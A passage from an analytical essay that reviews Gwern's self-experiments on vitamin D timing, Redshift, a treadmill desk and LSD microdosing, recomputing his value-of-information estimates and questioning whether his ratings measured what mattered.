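Unlike with magnesium, Gwern was not considering giving up vitamin D. He took it for reasons unrelated to sleep, usually in the morning, but about one day in five he didn't get round to it until the evening. Seth Roberts, another self-experimenter, had suggested from a few anecdotes that taking it late harmed sleep. The body makes vitamin D in sunlight, so Gwern found it plausible that a capsule at bedtime would act as a false signal of daytime. He gave the idea a 50% chance.

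### Vitamin D in the evening

Gwern reasoned that any harm had to be small, or he would have noticed it already. He also wasn't willing to change his routine much for better sleep, so he valued an undisturbed night at ten cents. With an information quality of 90%, his estimate in *Vitamin D sleep experiments* is:

```
$0.10 × 0.20 × 365.25 = $7.3 a year
($7.3 ÷ ln 1.05) × 0.90 × 0.50 = $67.3
```

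That justifies 9.6 hours of work. Making the capsules took about an hour and the analysis several more, so Gwern thought the experiment was worth more than the time it took.

Gwern uses the right probability here, since he would change his habits only if evening vitamin D was harmful. But he compares the test with the wrong alternative. In the February 2026 interview (van Nostrand and Branwen), he says that taking vitamin D in the morning is free, and that the cost-effective choice would have been to take it then and never in the evening. He ran the trial because he was curious.

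Our table gives the yearly value of each choice, using his figures.

| | Evening use harms sleep (50%) | Evening use is harmless (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes take it in the evening | −$7.30 | $0 | −$3.65 |
| Always take it in the morning | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Always taking vitamin D in the morning is at least as good in both cases, so even a perfect test adds nothing. If the harm were ten times larger, Gwern's formula would give $673, but the test would still be worth nothing.

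Taking vitamin D in the morning may have required some effort, since Gwern presumably had some reason for forgetting it. We calculate that a perfect test would be worth the most, but still only $37, if the effort of remembering is valued at five cents each time. If it is valued at more than ten cents, he should keep taking some of the vitamin D in the evening whatever the test showed.

The trial ran in January and February 2012. Each night Gwern took either vitamin D or a placebo in the dark, and in the morning he checked which it had been. After a placebo night he took his usual vitamin D in the morning, so his total intake stayed the same and only the timing varied. The analysis covers 41 nights. On vitamin D nights he slept 20 minutes less (p = 0.08) and had 15 minutes less REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams (p = 0.02). His rating of how rested he felt on waking fell by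 half a point, from an average of 2.8 (p = 0.007). Only this last result remained significant after he corrected for testing several measures.

That rating is also the measure most easily influenced by expectation, and the blinding was imperfect. On the nights when Gwern leaned towards an answer about whether he had taken vitamin D, he was right 25 times out of 31. A bad night's sleep could have told him that he had taken it. He also suspected that his heart beat faster about ten minutes after a dose, and worried that this defeated the blinding.

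Gwern counted 20 minutes less sleep with vitamin D as a harm, although he had welcomed 54 minutes less with melatonin. His morning ratings partly support treating the two differently, because they were slightly higher with melatonin and clearly lower with vitamin D.

Gwern gave up evening vitamin D, and in 2026 he still takes it only in the morning. At ten cents a night, that habit has a present value of about $150. He might never have changed without a result to persuade him, but then the trial gave him motivation rather than information he needed.

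### Morning vitamin D, the treadmill desk and Redshift

Gwern reasoned better about his next trial, which compared taking vitamin D in the morning with taking none at all. He was 70% confident that morning vitamin D would help his sleep, but he put the value of finding out at "essentially zero". He would keep taking it in the morning unless it did substantial harm, and he put the chance of any harm at 5% at most. The same reasoning would have given him a value of zero for the evening trial.

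He ran the morning trial anyway, in eight blocks of about a week, because it was "cool and interesting". He found no difference (p = 0.99). His car caught fire during the trial, which visibly lowered his mood ratings for a week. In an early analysis, he found that he woke feeling better on vitamin D, but that result disappeared when he switched to a method that allowed for correlations between the measures.

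He had also expected little from the daytime modafinil trial, which he ran mostly so he could tell people it did nothing special for him. In *Treadmill desk observations*, he tested whether walking interfered with particular tasks. He first compared his typing scores on the treadmill with three years of earlier scores and found that he typed 5 words a minute faster while walking. But he had been improving with practice throughout those years, and once he allowed for that, walking made him about 1.4 words a minute slower.

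Roberts had also claimed that walking made flashcards easier to remember. From August 2013 to May 2014, Gwern randomly chose whether to review his flashcards on the treadmill or sitting down. Over 5,854 reviews, his average grade was 0.05 points lower on the treadmill, on a scale from 0 to 5. The effect was small, but the question was more useful than the one about evening vitamin D, because both options were free and either could have been better before the trial.

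The most consequential of these experiments involved Redshift, a free program that reddens a computer screen at night. Blue light suppresses the body's melatonin, so a redder screen should make it easier to fall asleep. Gwern already used the program and believed in it. In *Redshift sleep experiment*, he calls the trial "value-less" because he would change his behaviour only if Redshift made his sleep worse, which he considered highly unlikely. The trial took little effort, since a script randomly switched the program on or off each day and kept the records.

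The Redshift experiment ran for 533 days, from May 2012 to November 2013, with Redshift on for 220 of them. On those days Gwern went to bed 19 minutes earlier on average, with a 95% confidence interval that we calculate at 10 to 28 minutes. The summary at the top of his page rounds this up to half an hour. To his surprise, his sleep was otherwise no better. He fell asleep about 2 minutes sooner and felt slightly more rested, but neither difference was significant, and he had 3 minutes less deep sleep.

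The 19-minute difference is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. In September 2012 Gwern removed some software that Redshift depended on, and he didn't notice until January that his screen had stopped turning red. He counted all those days as "off". By our count they make up about a third of the "off" days, and they fall in one stretch of autumn and winter. If he went to bed later in those months for some other reason, part of the difference was not due to Redshift. In 2019 he tried to fit a model that allowed for changes over time, but he gave up because the computation was too slow.

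At the time, he concluded only that the result justified keeping Redshift installed, which he would have done anyway. But in van Nostrand and Branwen, he says he has been a "religious" user ever since. He sets his phones and monitors to dim or redden at night, and about seven years before the interview he bought smart bulbs that turn his living room red over the day. He says the experiment convinced him, but he remembers it as improving his sleep quality, which his write-up doesn't support.

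His estimate of zero covered only the decision whether to keep one program on one laptop. A clear result could also lead him to change the rest of his lighting, and the value of information includes every decision that a result might affect. If that change were worth ten cents a night, his figure for vitamin D, we calculate that its present value would be about $750. A one-in-ten chance that the trial would lead to it would then be worth about $75, more than he had estimated for the evening vitamin D trial.

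### LSD microdosing

Microdosing means regularly taking a psychedelic drug in amounts too small to produce its usual effects. Enthusiasts said that microdosing LSD improved their mood, work and creativity, but Gwern found no blinded or randomized self-experiments on it. In *LSD microdosing RCT*, he estimated the value of such a trial before running it and, unusually for him, included factors besides money and time.

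Regular use would cost $183 a year, or $3,751 in present value. He used the same figure for the benefit, on the grounds that a noticeable improvement seemed worth about 50 cents a day. He gave the effect a 50% chance of being real and let the information quality range from 20% to 80%, depending on how large the effect was. Against this he set $80 for materials and time and $700 for legal risk, which he calculated as a 1 in 145 chance of a conviction that would cost him $100,000:

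```
low:  0.2 × 0.5 × $3,751 − $80 − $700 = −$405
high: 0.8 × 0.5 × $3,751 − $80 − $700 = +$720
```

Multiplying by the chance that the drug works is correct for someone who doesn't take it yet. But if the benefit is worth 50 cents a day and the drug costs 50 cents a day, a successful trial gains him nothing, and he loses $780 on running it. The estimate makes sense only if the 50 cents is what remains after paying for the drug. By our calculation, microdosing that worked would have to be worth between 76 cents and $1.54 a day for the trial to break even, depending on the information quality.

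Gwern's estimate of the legal risk is also rough. He divided an estimate of yearly convictions by the number of people who try hallucinogens for the first time each year. The result is closer to a user's lifetime risk of conviction than to the risk from one six-month trial, and he noted that many of those convicted were probably sellers. He rounded the health risk to zero and discussed the damage to his reputation at length without putting a number on it.

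From September 2012 to March 2013, Gwern tested LSD in about 20 pairs of three-day blocks. One block in each pair began with LSD in water and the other with plain water, in random order, and he didn't know which was which until the pair was complete. His guesses about which block was LSD were only slightly better than chance. He had chosen his measures and analysis in advance, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. On LSD, his combined rating of mood and productivity was 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale (p = 0.27), and his creativity rating was 0.12 points lower on a three-point scale (p = 0.28). His rating of how he felt on waking was 0.37 points higher (p = 0.011 before the correction).

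We calculate a 95% confidence interval of −0.40 to +0.11 points for the change in the mood and productivity rating. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the analysis treats days within a block as independent. Even so, a large improvement in the rating is very unlikely.

Gwern refused to run a second LSD trial, although critics could say he had taken the wrong dose. The first had taken six months, and he thought a candidate that had failed its first test didn't justify more. He had not been microdosing before the trial, so the result did not change what he did. A favourable result could have led him to start, whereas no result of the evening vitamin D trial would have given him anything new to do. He writes that in later research by others, the better studies have found fewer effects, and the benefits people report often disagree with objective measurements.

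### Measuring the wrong thing

Before analysing the LSD data, Gwern asked James Fadiman, the researcher whose reports had interested him in microdosing, how he would explain a null result. Fadiman expected a positive result, but his favourite explanation for a null was that simple daily ratings might not be sensitive enough to detect the changes people described, such as eating a healthier lunch or concentrating for an hour longer. Any failed trial could be excused this way, but Gwern later came to a similar view of his own measurements.

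By the time of the 2026 interview, Gwern had not run an experiment for several years. He kept getting null results for things that he was fairly sure had an effect, or that he felt were affecting something he hadn't measured. He also noticed that his best days looked bad in his records. On such a day he becomes absorbed in one project, skips the gym and goes to bed late. If a treatment gave him more days like that, most of his measures would fall, and he would conclude that it was harming him.

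Information quality, as Gwern used it, doesn't account for the fact that a trial can have excellent statistical power to detect a change in a rating that has little to do with a good life. In our example below, a person is 50% confident that a supplement helps and then gets a negative result from a trial with a 5% false-positive rate. In the second row, there is a 50% chance that the benefit is of a kind that doesn't affect the ratings.

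| | Belief after a negative result, 90% power | Belief after a negative result, 100% power |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings always reflect the benefit | 10% | 0% |
| Ratings reflect it half the time | 36% | 33% |

More data can settle the question when the ratings are reliable. If the ratings miss half of the possible benefits, even unlimited data lowers the person's belief only from 36% to 33%. If a real benefit makes the ratings fall, more data would make the person more confident in the wrong answer.

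This also weakens some of his earlier conclusions. The magnesium trials gave strong evidence that magnesium lowered his ratings, but lower ratings don't necessarily mean worse days. Redshift improved only his bedtime, and in the interview he uses going to bed on time as an example of a measure that can get worse on a productive day. He did have a separate reason to care about his bedtime, because he wanted to keep hours closer to other people's and not sleep past noon.

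Gwern contrasts all this with evening vitamin D, where he had a clear hypothesis and could measure the outcome directly, but didn't need the answer. Most self-experimenters want to be happier, healthier or more productive in general, and he no longer believed he could measure that. He has since sketched a statistical model in which a hidden quantity can rise while most of the recorded measures fall, but he has tried it only in a toy simulation.

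### What the estimates leave out

In the interview, Gwern says he still sometimes does explicit value-of-information calculations, but that they are "always so incomplete". He uses them to work out the consequences of what he already believes and to make himself ask how useful a result would be, and then lets his gut decide.

Most of his estimates leave out the harm an experiment does while it is running. He ended the Redshift trial partly because he didn't think more data was worth further damage to his sleep. He stopped the flashcard trial because the daily randomizing was weakening his habit of reviewing. *Zeo sleep self-experiments* describes a trial of bedtime push-ups that he abandoned once he was convinced they were keeping him awake. These harms are trivial at ten cents a night, but they were enough to make him stop.

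The calculations also leave out Gwern's curiosity, which explains more of his choices than the dollar figures do. He says he tested LSD out of curiosity, as a public service, and for the fun of taking on the most hyped substance of the time. Looking back, he thinks he got little from his experiments beyond write-ups and practice in statistics.

The public-service motive is relevant to Gwern's argument that having an audience wouldn't change which experiment he should run first. He allowed one exception, that the order could change if readers cared more about some experiments than others, for example if they cared about modafinil but not vitamin D.

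That exception fits Gwern's LSD trial well. By our calculation, a single reader who quit useless microdosing instead of continuing it for five years would save about $790, slightly more than the $780 he estimated the whole trial cost, including legal risk. No reader could save nearly as much by moving vitamin D to the morning.

Gwern also made these trials look cheaper than they were by valuing his time at around the minimum wage. At $28 an hour, his estimate for evening vitamin D would justify only 2.4 hours of work, less than he spent. For LSD, he counted about three hours of taking doses, at $8 an hour, and nothing for design, analysis or writing. If those took 20 hours, and all his time was worth $28 an hour, the best case would fall from $720 to under $100.

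By 2026, Gwern thought the returns on his time from AI had overtaken those from self-experiments. He answered "Absolutely" to a question about this, written by Google's Gemini model and added to the interview. Developments in AI kept distracting him from his new model of productivity, and he asked how he could bother with a self-experiment that "may take a year to produce a null".
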